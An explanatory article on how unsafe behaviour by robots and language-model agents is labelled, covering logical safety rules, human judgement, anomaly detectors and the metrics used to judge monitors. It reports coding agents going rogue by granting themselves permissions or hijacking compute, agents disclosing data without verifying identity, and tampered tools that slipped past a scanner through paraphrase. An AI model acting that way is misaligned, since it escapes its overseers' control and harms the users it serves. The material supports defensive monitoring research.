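# Labelling unsafe behaviour in AI systems with logical rules, human judgement and anomaly detection

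## What a label of unsafe behaviour records and how it is judged

An unsafe-behaviour label identifies an action, a moment or a whole run as unsafe in the record of what an AI system did. Engineers need these labels to train a system to stop behaving dangerously and to test the monitors that should stop it in time. The systems range from robots to language-model agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands and using other software.

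Suppose an owner asks a household robot for a mug of water. The robot fills a mug at the kitchen tap and carries it to a desk. One day it tips the mug over an open laptop. Another day it delivers the water without spilling any but leaves the tap running. Later, to free a gripper, it drapes a damp tea towel over an electric heater. Spilling water on a laptop is a standard example of a hazard. *HazardArena* (2026), a collection of test tasks for robots, includes it among its electrical hazards, along with power strips and wall outlets. The towel on the heater represents hazards that nobody anticipated and no list includes.

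The robot works in a loop. At any moment the world is in some state, such as the mug being half full, the laptop open and the arm raised. Sensors supply observations of that state, and the robot's policy, the rule it has learned for choosing what to do next, uses them to pick an action such as closing the gripper or turning the wrist. The action changes the state, new observations arrive, and the loop repeats. One turn of the loop is a step, and the recorded sequence of steps in one run is a trajectory. The record is never complete. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a camera image can show an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain, so whoever labels the run afterwards may lack information they need to judge it.

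Labels come from three sources. A programmer can write a rule, such as "never tilt a container of liquid above an electrical device", and have a program check every step against it. A person can watch a robot, stop its arm, or show it how to do the job properly. A detector fitted to data from ordinary runs can flag a towel on a heater because nothing like it occurs in that data.

### Unsafe, unsuccessful, forbidden and unusual

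Using "unsafe" to mean "failed", "against the rules" or "odd" causes much confusion. Behaviour can have one of these properties without the others, and the household robot can provide a clear example of each.

Suppose a robot makes tea every afternoon and leaves the scalding mug at the edge of a low table, within a toddler's reach. This is unsafe, even though the task succeeds, no rule prohibits it and it happens daily. If the robot closes its gripper beside the mug, as it often does, and gives up, it has failed at the task but done nothing unsafe. If its owner has told it to keep out of the study and it still goes in each morning to leave water on a bare desk, it breaks a rule but harms nobody. And if someone buys a mug shaped like a boot, the robot may serve the water well even though the mug is unlike any object it has handled before.

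A robot can complete its task unsafely or fail at it safely, and *SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happened in simulated kitchens. Two people watched 600 runs by a robot policy called GR00T N1.5 and marked drops and collisions. Of the 520 runs they kept, 83 were unsafe, and the robot completed its task in 41 of those. Another 79 runs failed safely. Labelling every failed run as unsafe would therefore miss about half of the unsafe runs, and about two-thirds of the runs labelled unsafe would in fact be safe.

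The size of the overlap also depends on what counts as unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same family of simulated kitchens but replaced the human viewers with numerical limits on force, movement and tilt. Between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy, with GR00T N1.5 the highest. About 10% of Kim and colleagues' successful runs were labelled unsafe. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and Kim and colleagues set doubtful runs aside, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. A five-millimetre limit on moving neighbouring objects will catch nudges that a person watching a video lets pass.

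A rule can flag safe behaviour or miss unsafe behaviour. Fan and colleagues limit the tilt of a held object to 15 degrees, as a stand-in for spilling, but switch the limit off when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack, which requires tilting it. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a safety framework for language-model agents, counts an attacker's unauthorised entry in an agent's long-term memory as unsafe even if no harm has followed yet. Both choices are reasonable, because a breach of permission can make later harm possible, while tilting a bottle to rack it does not. Leaving the choice unwritten causes trouble because two labellers may then make it differently.

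Unusual behaviour is easily confused with unsafe behaviour. *Don't forget to put the milk back!* (Mullen, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a stove left on and milk left out as "anomalies" in the home. These are dangerous or unsanitary, but if somebody forgets the stove every week, a detector fitted on that kitchen's records would treat a hot unattended burner as normal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses unfamiliarity more carefully. It takes several unfamiliar observations in a row as a warning that the robot is about to fail, since errors tend to compound once a policy is in unfamiliar conditions. Someone still has to decide whether the predicted failure would cause harm.

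### What the label has to contain

In one record from Kim and colleagues' dataset, a robot was told to move a pear from a cabinet to a counter. The label marks the run as unsafe, identifies the hazard as a drop caused by early release, places the onset at frame 84, and notes that the task succeeded. It also includes a one-sentence explanation that the robot let go of the pear before it had reached a stable position. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that operate Android phones, records only whether the run was safe, the first unsafe step and the category of risk.

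A label can apply to a state, an action, a step or a whole trajectory, and the choice changes what the label means. A tap running in an empty kitchen is an unsafe state, however it came about. Tipping a mug is an unsafe action only in some states, and is harmless over the sink. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) defines each hazard as an action together with the properties of the objects involved, then edits those properties to produce safe and unsafe versions of each test case. For example, wiping a stove burner is fine when it is cold and dangerous when it is hot. Action labels without states would teach a robot either to wipe all burners or to wipe none. A step label covers both the state and the action. A trajectory label gives one verdict for the entire run, and usually, as in Sun and colleagues' work, a single unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

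Suppose the run with the running tap has thirty steps. The robot opens the tap at step 5, the mug is full at step 9, the robot turns away at step 10, and it puts the mug on the desk at step 30. A program then inspects the kitchen, finds the water running and labels the trajectory unsafe. The label applies equally to all thirty actions, although opening the tap was necessary and carrying the mug was fine. The robot should have closed the tap at step 10, and because the fault is an omission, no single action in the record looks wrong by itself. Training the robot to avoid everything it did in that run might stop it from opening taps at all.

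Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) encounter this case in *SafeBranch*. Their automatic check for a sink left running applies only after the task is complete, so they use a second AI model to review the run and identify the responsible step. They acknowledge that it sometimes picks the wrong one. Such hazards are common in the household scenes of Farag and colleagues, where an average of about seven out of twelve arise after the robot has finished its task.

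A trajectory's onset step is the step at which it becomes unsafe. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *StepSafe* that a monitor that must act in time needs more than one point. For each unsafe run, they record the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks a rule (the onset in the ordinary sense), and the last step at which somebody could still prevent the harm. In the laptop example, the risk becomes visible when the robot swings a full mug over the keyboard, and the tilt of its wrist both breaks the rule and ends the chance to prevent damage. In the tap example, the robot breaks the rule by turning away, but somebody can still prevent the flood until the sink overflows.

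People mostly agree on which step of a run first becomes unsafe. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) told reviewers to choose the earliest action that would cause a concrete hazard if the agent carried it out, and to ignore actions that merely looked sensitive or alarming. On the collections of agent runs where they checked agreement, two reviewers chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases and came within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. Where the record gave no reliable answer, Lin and colleagues kept the verdict on the run but excluded the run from their measurements of timing. Careful people differ by a step fairly often, so treating a detector that is one step out as simply wrong makes little sense. Sun and colleagues give partial credit that shrinks with the distance from the labelled step.

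The reason attached to a label is less reliable than the verdict. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The record shows a missed grasp, but the position estimate may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and each cause needs a different repair. Labels for software agents have the same weakness. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students independently classified 50 unsafe trajectories. They matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on both the source of the risk and the resulting harm, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong, which is what an engineer most wants to know when deciding what to fix.

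A label should also indicate how sure the labeller was. Kim and colleagues excluded 80 of their 600 runs because the annotators had attached notes to them. Some showed very light contact or a fall from just above the surface, some contained several unsafe behaviours at once, and some fitted none of the prepared categories. In one, the robot released an object onto a burner grate and the object toppled off. Excluding these runs made the remaining labels tidier, but a robot at work will meet such cases. The two annotators also labelled different tasks, so no run was labelled by both and we cannot tell how often they would have disagreed.

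*JANUS* (2026) keeps doubtful cases and grades them "potentially unsafe", a middle grade given to about three in ten of its 75,180 examples. The grade is useful but slightly muddled, because it covers runs that show real risk without explicit harmful intent, and a labeller can be quite certain that a run is risky in that way. A yes-or-no label also doesn't record severity. Fan and colleagues set a limit of 200 newtons, and a contact of 201 newtons gets the same label as an impact of 500, so they add a score for how far a run exceeded the limit.

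### Measuring a source of labels

To judge a source, one compares its flags with labels that one has reason to trust. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested several detectors on runs by coding agents. In half of the runs the agent went "rogue", meaning that it departed from its authorised task in a way that caused or risked harm. One of the detectors was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which read each run step by step. Its published error rates correspond to these counts:

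| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogue runs | 103 | 5 | 108 |
| Clean runs | 6 | 102 | 108 |
| Total | 109 | 107 | 216 |

Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags, here 103 of 108, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 6 of 108, or just under 6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, here 103 of 109, or 94%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 50% because Felicia and colleagues built the test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. They calculate that precision would fall to about 60% if the base rate were 8.1% and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

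Coverage, which is not in the table, is the range of kinds of unsafe behaviour that a source can label. Another detector in the same test checked the agents against 23 categories of constraint, but it caught none of the runs in which an agent gave itself extra permissions or hijacked computing resources. Its overall recall of 24% does not reveal those two gaps. Recall can even be high when coverage is poor, if the test set leaves out the same hazards as the detector. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their eight families of limits would need further signals to detect spilled liquid, heat damage or closeness to people. A test set made from those limits would therefore not show that the detector misses a laptop soaked by a spill.

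All of these figures also depend on whether the label applies to a whole run or a single step. Felicia and colleagues also tried a set of 847 text patterns, which flagged 86% of the rogue runs but also 78% of the clean ones. On average, its first alarm came five steps before the agent had done anything wrong, so many of its flags labelled the run correctly but the step wrongly. For robots, the figures also depend on how many chances each one had to do harm, since a robot that picks up fifty objects has more opportunities to drop one than a robot that picks up two. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied, such as each time a grasp begins.

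### Stopping an action and labelling it later

The same detector can block an action as it happens or label it afterwards for training. Sun and colleagues use theirs both ways, checking each step as a live guard and the whole trajectory for later analysis. A live guard has only the steps so far and must decide before the robot acts; the one that Lin and colleagues built takes 25 milliseconds on average. A false alarm stops the robot until someone releases it, and a missed hazard can cause immediate damage, such as a spill on a laptop. The reviewers who labelled runs for Lin and colleagues had time to look at what followed each action and settle their disagreements. Delay matters little when labelling for training, and a single missed run affects only one training example. Repeated mistakes are more serious, because a robot trained on labels that wrongly mark opening the tap as the unsafe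 action will learn not to open taps.

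## Writing safety rules as logical predicates

An engineer who writes a rule decides in advance which step to label unsafe, so a good rule can flag the failure to close a tap without flagging the act of opening it. For a program to apply the rule, the rule must consist of safety predicates, which are statements about states and actions that the program can evaluate as true or false at each step of a trajectory.

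In the mug and laptop example, the engineer first names the hazard, which is water reaching electrical equipment, and then identifies the relevant facts in the record. Few robots have a sensor for spilled water, but the record contains the angle of the wrist, the positions of the mug and the laptop, and whether the robot has emptied the mug since last filling it. From these facts the engineer defines three predicates. `tilted` is true when the held container leans more than 15 degrees from upright, `full` is true when the robot has filled the container and not yet emptied it, and `above_device` is true when the container is over something on a list of electrical devices.

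None of these is dangerous alone. The robot has to tilt the mug over the sink, and it may carry a full mug past the laptop without trouble. The danger lies in the combination:

unsafe = tilted ∧ full ∧ above_device

In this section, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and → means "if ... then". A program evaluates the combined formula at every step. If the robot fills the mug at step 9, swings it over the laptop at step 18 and tips it at step 20, the formula first becomes true at step 20. The program records that step as the onset and the rule's name as the reason. It can label ten thousand recorded runs this way overnight. Human judgement enters only through the definitions, so the rule doesn't protect a tablet if nobody put it on the list of devices.

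### A rule about one action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for rules of this kind, which they apply to coding agents, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. A rule has a trigger (the event that wakes it), a check (one or more predicates) and an enforcement (what to do about it). The core of their rule against damage from pouring is three lines long:

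```
trigger pour
check   !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the robot is about to pour, the program looks up the target in a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop is not on the list, so the check is true and the program stops the robot before it pours. This is close to how the rule works in practice, since one test instruction tells the robot to fill a mug and pour it onto a laptop, and a harmless version replaces the laptop with a houseplant.

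In AgentSpec, a violation occurs when the trigger event happens and every predicate in the check is true. The predicates therefore describe the unsafe condition, and it is easy to write them backwards. Without the exclamation mark, which means "not", the rule would stop the robot from watering plants and let it pour water on laptops. Adding a predicate makes a rule narrower, because one more thing must be true before it fires. A rule with no predicates fires at every trigger, so it bans the action. The grammar has no "or", but writing two rules has the same effect.

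One rule for coding agents is meant to catch agents that pass on untrusted content. It fires when a program both requests data from a website outside an approved list and writes output. But the check only establishes that both things happen somewhere in the program, so a script that fetched an untrusted page and printed only "finished" would also trigger it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing where the data goes would be more accurate.

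The effect of leaving an item out of a rule depends on whether the rule lists what is allowed or what is dangerous. The pouring rule lists what is allowed, so the robot stops unnecessarily if the engineer forgets to include the kitchen sink. The `above_device` predicate lists what is dangerous, so forgetting an item leaves a hazard undetected. To produce labels for training, an engineer can keep the trigger and the check and replace `stop` with an instruction to record the step number.

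### Rules about order and deadlines

A rule about a single action can't properly catch the running tap, because the fault is something the robot did not do. Catching it requires temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on the order and timing of events. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) sets out the standard version, linear temporal logic, whose main operator is "until". The formula *p* U *q* ("*p* until *q*") is true at a given step if *q* is true at that step or a later one, and *p* is true at every step before that. Other operators are defined from it. "Eventually *q*", written F *q*, is "true until *q*", which puts no condition on the steps before *q*. "Always *p*", written G *p*, is defined as ¬F ¬*p*, which means that *p* is never false.

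A deadline goes in as a subscript. F<sub>[0,5]</sub> *q* means that *q* is true now or at one of the next five steps. The rule that a tap turned on must be off within five steps then reads:

G (tap_on → F<sub>[0,5]</sub> ¬tap_on)

The formula requires that whenever the tap is on, it is off within the next five steps. In the thirty-step run with the running tap, the robot opens the tap at step 5, so it has until step 10 to close it. The tap is still running at step 10, and nothing the robot does afterwards can satisfy the formula. The program marks the onset at step 10, where the robot turns away from the sink, and records no violation at the other twenty-nine steps. The engineer chose five steps as a guess at how long a mug takes to fill, and a robot filling a bucket would break the rule without doing any harm.

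A program needs only a countdown to apply such a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives one for any rule of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within *k* steps". The countdown starts at *k* when the trigger becomes true, drops by one at each step, and resets if the required response occurs. If it runs out first, the rule is violated. The paper's transition table allows one more step than the formula. With *k* = 5 and a tap opened at step 5, the counter reaches zero at step 10 but registers the violation only at step 11, and it would still accept a tap closed at step 11. This hardly matters in the paper's driving rules, where a step lasts a tenth of a second, but in a five-step household rule it moves the onset label. Starting the count at *k* − 1 corrects it.

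Most household rules fit a few patterns. *RoboSafe* (2025), a safeguard for household robots, uses three. A prerequisite requires one action before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before starting it. An obligation requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, as with the tap. An adjacency rule requires the follow-up to come immediately.

Prerequisites contain a trap for anyone writing them by hand. The obvious formula for the fork is ¬microwave_on U fork_removed. But "until" requires the fork to come out at some point, so a robot that spends the day watering plants and never touches the microwave breaks the rule. The engineer has to add an alternative:

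(¬microwave_on U fork_removed) ∨ G ¬microwave_on

#### Runs that stop too early

Bauer and colleagues give a formula one of three verdicts when a recording stops partway through a run. The formula is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the recording stops at step 8, with the tap running and two steps left before the deadline. The tap rule is inconclusive, because the robot might have closed the tap at step 9. An onset label needs the earliest step at which a violation becomes certain, and the monitor built by Bauer and colleagues reports the violation at that step.

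For some rules, a finite run can give only one kind of conclusive verdict. It can refute "the robot never tips water over a device" but cannot prove it, since the robot might still tip water at the next step. A single closing proves "the robot eventually closes the tap", but if the rule has no deadline, no finite run can refute it. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) splits the inconclusive verdict in two, according to whether the run so far suggests future violation or compliance.

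When a recording ends with a duty still outstanding, the right training label depends on why the recording stopped. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats the end of a session as final, so an outstanding duty counts as a failure. That is right for a robot that leaves water running, reports its task complete and goes back to its charger. It is wrong if the recording stopped at step 8 because the camera's memory was full. That run should be labelled "undecided", and the engineer should either leave it out or find a longer recording.

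### Measuring how close a run came

When a predicate compares a number with a limit, the program can record the difference as well as the verdict, much as Fan and colleagues score how far a run exceeds their limits. Fainekos and Pappas developed an early version of this idea in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Researchers usually call the difference "robustness", but this section calls it the margin. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the distance from the limit.

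Take the rule "always stay at least 0.5 metres from a person" and a run of four steps:

| Step | Distance (m) | Distance minus 0.5 (m) | Rule satisfied at this step? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | no |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | yes |

Because "always" requires the condition to hold at every step, the margin of the whole run is the smallest number in the third column, −0.1 metres. The robot violated the rule at step 3, where it came ten centimetres too close.

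*Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) defines the other operators similarly, alongside their yes-or-no versions. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its window, because the condition needs to hold only once. The step with the worst margin may differ from the step where the violation began, so a program should store both. If the distances had been 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the margin would be −0.4, from step 3, but the robot would have first broken the rule at step 2.

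Margins also make the inconclusive verdict more informative. After the first two readings in the table, the final margin cannot exceed 0.3, because a minimum can only fall, and it cannot drop below −0.5, because distances are never negative. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) describes such an interval for partial recordings. The verdict remains inconclusive while the interval includes both positive and negative values. The third reading lowers the upper end to −0.1, so the violation is certain whatever happens at step 4.

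#### What the margin adds to training

Suppose a robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people, but passes at 10 centimetres early in training and at 40 later. Yes-or-no labels mark both runs as unsafe, so the training program can't detect the improvement. The margin, which is the robot's distance minus the required distance in metres, measures that improvement by rising from −0.4 to −0.1. It also distinguishes a robot that habitually passes at 51 centimetres, and will break the rule the first time somebody leans over, from one that keeps a metre away. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) uses a smoothed margin that is differentiable almost everywhere, so the training program can calculate how a small change to the controller would alter the margin.

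However, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that the margin is unsuitable as a step-by-step reward for long tasks, because it is a minimum over the past. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and reward, normally assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. For example, two robots may both stand 0.9 metres from a person at step 4, but if one of them came within 0.4 metres earlier, its margin cannot rise above −0.1 however well it now behaves. One remedy is to include the lowest margin so far in the state that the robot observes. Another is to reward each step by its own distance and use the minimum to label the whole run.

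Mixed units cause a harder problem. Suppose a rule combines the half-metre limit with a limit of 200 newtons on contact force, and the robot is 0.3 metres inside the first and 20 newtons inside the second. The rule's margin is the smaller number, 0.3, so it reflects only distance, although 20 newtons out of 200 may be the tighter margin. Dividing each margin by its limit helps, but somebody still has to decide whether a tenth of one limit is as serious as a tenth of the other. Wang, Wei and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their system with a margin-based monitor for self-driving cars, whose rules mix speeds, distances and yes-or-no facts. At its lowest published threshold, the monitor gave no advance warning in three of seven scenarios.

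The tap is either on or off, so there is no distance to measure. Slack in time is more useful. A robot that closes the tap at step 8, with a deadline at step 10, has two steps to spare. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a general measure of this sort, based on how far a trajectory can shift in time before the verdict changes.

### Before the action or after the run

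A program can evaluate the same formula at different times, and the timing affects what it can catch. The pouring rule is checked before the robot acts. In a financial example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent may issue a refund only after somebody approves it, and for no more than $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, the program blocks the call. The program can also apply the formula to a recorded run to label it. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live check and the later check agree for rules that a run breaks at a definite step.

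A check on the final state is much cruder, because it misses violations that leave no trace in that state or that depend on the order of events. In the four-step run above, the robot finishes 0.9 metres from the person and passes. In the refund example, the account records would show an approval and a $40 refund whichever came first.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often agents break rules while passing a customer-service test that scores only the final state of a database. They converted 37 rules from the written policies into formulas and replayed 4,464 recorded conversations. Claude 3.7, an older model from Anthropic, completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in four attempts out of four, depending on the type of business. When success also required following every rule, the figure was zero for every type of business. Between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke the same rule, which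 forbids sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. This is forbidden behaviour only in the narrow sense that it breaks a written rule, and it is hard to see whom it hurts. The result shows that final-state checks miss broken procedures, but it is little evidence of how much harm they miss.

Final-state checks have an advantage with physical hazards because they do not depend on what the robot intended. If its elbow knocks the mug over, no `pour` event occurs and the pouring rule does not apply, but a final-state check can still detect the wet laptop. Similarly, the simplest way to find a tap left on is to look at the sink when the robot has finished, as SafeBranch does. A check before the action can use only the plan and the state so far. For labelling, it is sensible to run the formula over every recorded state, including the last, and to use the final-state check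 to find runs whose fault the formula missed.

### What Agent-C and ProbGuard can express

Suppose the house has two taps. The robot opens the one in the kitchen and the one in the bathroom, then closes the kitchen tap twice. A single predicate called `tap_on` cannot handle this, and the engineer would need a separate copy of the rule for each tap. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C that avoids the copying. Its rules refer to calls, meaning commands that an agent issues to a tool, and to the values in those calls. In its notation the tap rule would be:

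After(open(tap = *a*), True, close(tap = *b*), *a* == *b*)

The word True means that the rule covers every opening, with no extra condition. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, which adds "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃) to the signs already introduced:

∀*t* [ call at *t* is open → ∃*t*′ > *t* ( call at *t*′ is close ∧ tap at *t*′ = tap at *t* ) ]

Every opening of a tap must be followed by a closing of the same tap. Before requires an earlier call rather than a later one. Seq requires two calls to occur in order, whereas Before is satisfied if neither happens. Forall requires a condition to hold for every call, and Exists requires it to hold for at least one.

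Each time the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules, and Agent-C rejects the call only if none could. It therefore blocks calls with the verdict "false" and allows those with the verdict "inconclusive". For example, it allows a tap to be open while the robot is working, but doesn't certify the run as safely finished until the robot has closed the tap.

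Agent-C can also use facts from outside the trajectory. One rule for a shop's customer-service agent requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. The payment method may not appear in the conversation, so a function written by the shop's developers looks it up in the order database. This works because the database is reliable, and Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes it during the check. That assumption would not be safe in a kitchen, where somebody else could turn on the tap.

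The published After cannot express a deadline. Its translation requires only that the tap be closed later, so a robot that floods the kitchen for twenty-four steps and then closes the tap has complied. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, agents followed the written rules 100% of the time, compared with 83.7% for GPT-5 unaided. The 100% figure follows from the design, which blocks any call that breaks the rules, so it is not evidence that the rules were right.

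Wang, Wei and colleagues built ProbGuard to answer a different question: given how things stand, how likely is a violation later? Their example is a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The unsafe state combines three predicates:

stove_on ∧ ¬in_kitchen ∧ (time away ≥ 10 minutes)

ProbGuard records each moment of a run as a list of which predicates are true. Three predicates allow at most eight such lists, and ProbGuard counts how often the robot moves from one to another. In its data, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard uses this model to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach the unsafe state. If that chance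 is 86% and the engineer has set a minimum of 90%, ProbGuard adds a warning to the robot's instructions while there is still time to turn the stove off.

Deadlines are easy to include because the countdown can be part of the state. Matching one tap with another is not easy unless the engineer defines predicates for each tap. The forecast can't account for anything the predicates omit. If the robot is more forgetful after someone interrupts it, and no predicate records interruptions, the 86% figure will be too high at some moments and too low at others.

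The estimates also rest on little data. Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 runs per task, while the strongest guarantee they discuss would need between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. In simulated driving, ProbGuard's longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, with the minimum chance of staying safe set at 70%. At that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe drive. Lowering the minimum to 30% removed the false alarms but shortened that warning to 12.57 seconds, and the warning in another collision scenario to about a third of a second. The household results are more encouraging. Warnings reduced unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, although completed tasks fell from 59% to 48%. Still, a forecast should not be used to label behaviour as unsafe. A robot that nearly leaves the stove unattended and then turns back has not behaved unsafely, and training it on the alarm would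 penalise turning back as well as the lapse. Forecasts are better used to pick out runs for a person to review.

### Predicates whose truth a language model judges

One way to use a language model is to have it write a predicate that ordinary code then evaluates. In *RoboSafe*, a model that reads images and text writes short checks, for instance that the held object is not a knife, fork or hammer, and a Python interpreter runs them. The model can get the rule wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which only 25% to 34% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. But a person can read the check and correct it once, and it then works the same way in every run. Xiao and colleagues have the model translate each formula back into English so that a person can check and correct it.

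Some predicates cannot be written as code. Whether a reply is insulting, or an email gives away a secret by implication, depends on meaning that a list of words cannot capture, so a language model has to judge the predicate each time. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is the classic example. It breaks down the desired behaviour of a chatbot into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or criticises the user for asking. For each kind of request, written rules combine the propositions and rank replies as ideal, less good or unacceptable. A refusal that does not criticise the user, for example, ranks above one that does. A second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and these probabilities feed into the reward that trains the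 chatbot.

Simpler versions of the method are still in use. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to stop refusing harmless requests, and uses GPT-5-mini to classify each reply as a refusal or not. The reward averages this classification with a helpfulness score from another model. A separate scale runs from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a reply that shuts the conversation down, with an instruction to choose the highest level that clearly applies. The scale grades text roughly as the margin grades distance, but nobody can measure whether the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. For agents, Xiao and colleagues mention AgentPex and PolicyGuard, which use learned models to score whole recorded runs.

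The first drawback of using a model's judgement instead of a formula is that the results are less repeatable. The formula for the half-metre rule always gives −0.1 for the run above, but a model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, random variation or an upgrade. OpenAI's researchers also found that the choice of grader had a large effect. Xiao and colleagues repeated a customer-service test three times with each of several safeguards. Within each type of business, results varied by at most 0.4 percentage points with their formulas and by 2 to 4 points with safeguards that relied on a model's judgement.

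Logical rules also give less certain results when a grader assigns probabilities to the propositions. If `tilted` and `full` are true, then `tilted ∧ full` is true. But if a grader gives each a probability of 90%, the probability that both hold could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how they are related. The problem is worse for "always" rules, where a judge that is accurate on single steps can still label trajectories poorly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of no false flag in a run of thirty safe steps is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The rule "no step is ever unsafe" would therefore wrongly label about a quarter of safe runs as unsafe.

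Finally, nobody can inspect a model's judgement as they would a list of wettable objects. If the pouring rule stops a robot at the sink, an engineer can find the missing entry and add it, but if a model misjudges a reply, rewording the prompt may upset other verdicts. Kamath and colleagues describe a model failing even at a simple check of sequence. The policy required an agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else, but the agent looked up an order and disclosed its details without confirming who was asking. A model called DynaGuard, which checked compliance with the policy in plain English, missed the violation. A Before rule would have caught it by checking the sequence of actions, without having to interpret the conversation.

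Code should check order, deadlines and amounts, leaving a learned model to judge only the predicates that depend on meaning. Robots will still rely on learned judgement, however carefully the engineer writes the rules. Even a simple predicate such as `tap_on`, if it comes from a camera, depends on a trained model deciding that a bright streak above the sink is running water. If the model is wrong, the formula will still be evaluated correctly, but on a false input.

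## Testing the rules for missed hazards and false alarms

Suppose the robot tips a mug of water over the laptop and the program records no violation. There may be no rule about liquids and electrical devices. There may be a rule that sets the tilt limit at 50 degrees when a full mug spills at 20. Or the rule might be fine, but the vision system misclassified the closed laptop as a tray, which made `above_device` false. The log looks the same in all three cases, but the first requires a new rule, the second a corrected rule, and the third better perception.

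To find the cause, a tester can take the recorded run, replace what the robot perceived with what was really there, and apply the same rules again. A simulator stores the true values, and for a real robot a person can mark them from video. If the program now flags the spill, the error was in perception. If it still flags nothing, either the rule meant to cover spills on electronics is defined wrongly or no such rule exists. The same check works for false alarms, except that a missing rule cannot cause one.

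### Hazards without a rule

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on SafeAgentBench, which contains risky and safe simulated household tasks. They wrote twelve rules by hand for 250 risky instructions in ten categories, such as fire, electric shock and breakage. The agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without the rules, and none in any category with them. It carried out no instructions in the liquid and spill damage category even without the rules, so that category can't show whether they help. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in thirteen of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed.

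However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, and the pouring rule alone stopped 96 of the risky instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rules cover a wide range of hazards.

*RoboSafe* tested AgentSpec on the same collection and got very different results. Three agents still carried out between 61% and 74% of the hazardous instructions with AgentSpec running, compared with 83% to 86% without it. On longer tasks where the danger lay in timing, such as a stove left on, agents produced safe plans about 9% of the time with AgentSpec and 10% without. RoboSafe is a rival system, and some of the gap may come from the agents and rules used in its tests. But it is plausible that, as the paper argues, fixed rules overlook dangers that depend on the situation, such as a fork left in the microwave.

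Some hazards do not appear in the facts that a rule can check. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), King, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Georgia recorded 4,047 sessions of a language-model agent using software tools. In one part of the study, where an attacker might have tampered with the tools, they tested a Cisco scanner that searches tool descriptions for suspicious wording. It flagged 15.9% of the malicious sessions and 16.3% of the others. Paraphrasing got past some of its patterns, but 52 of the 82 malicious modifications changed what a tool did without changing its description. A longer list of phrases would not catch those, so the engineer would need a record of what the tool does when it runs.

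### Rules that are too broad

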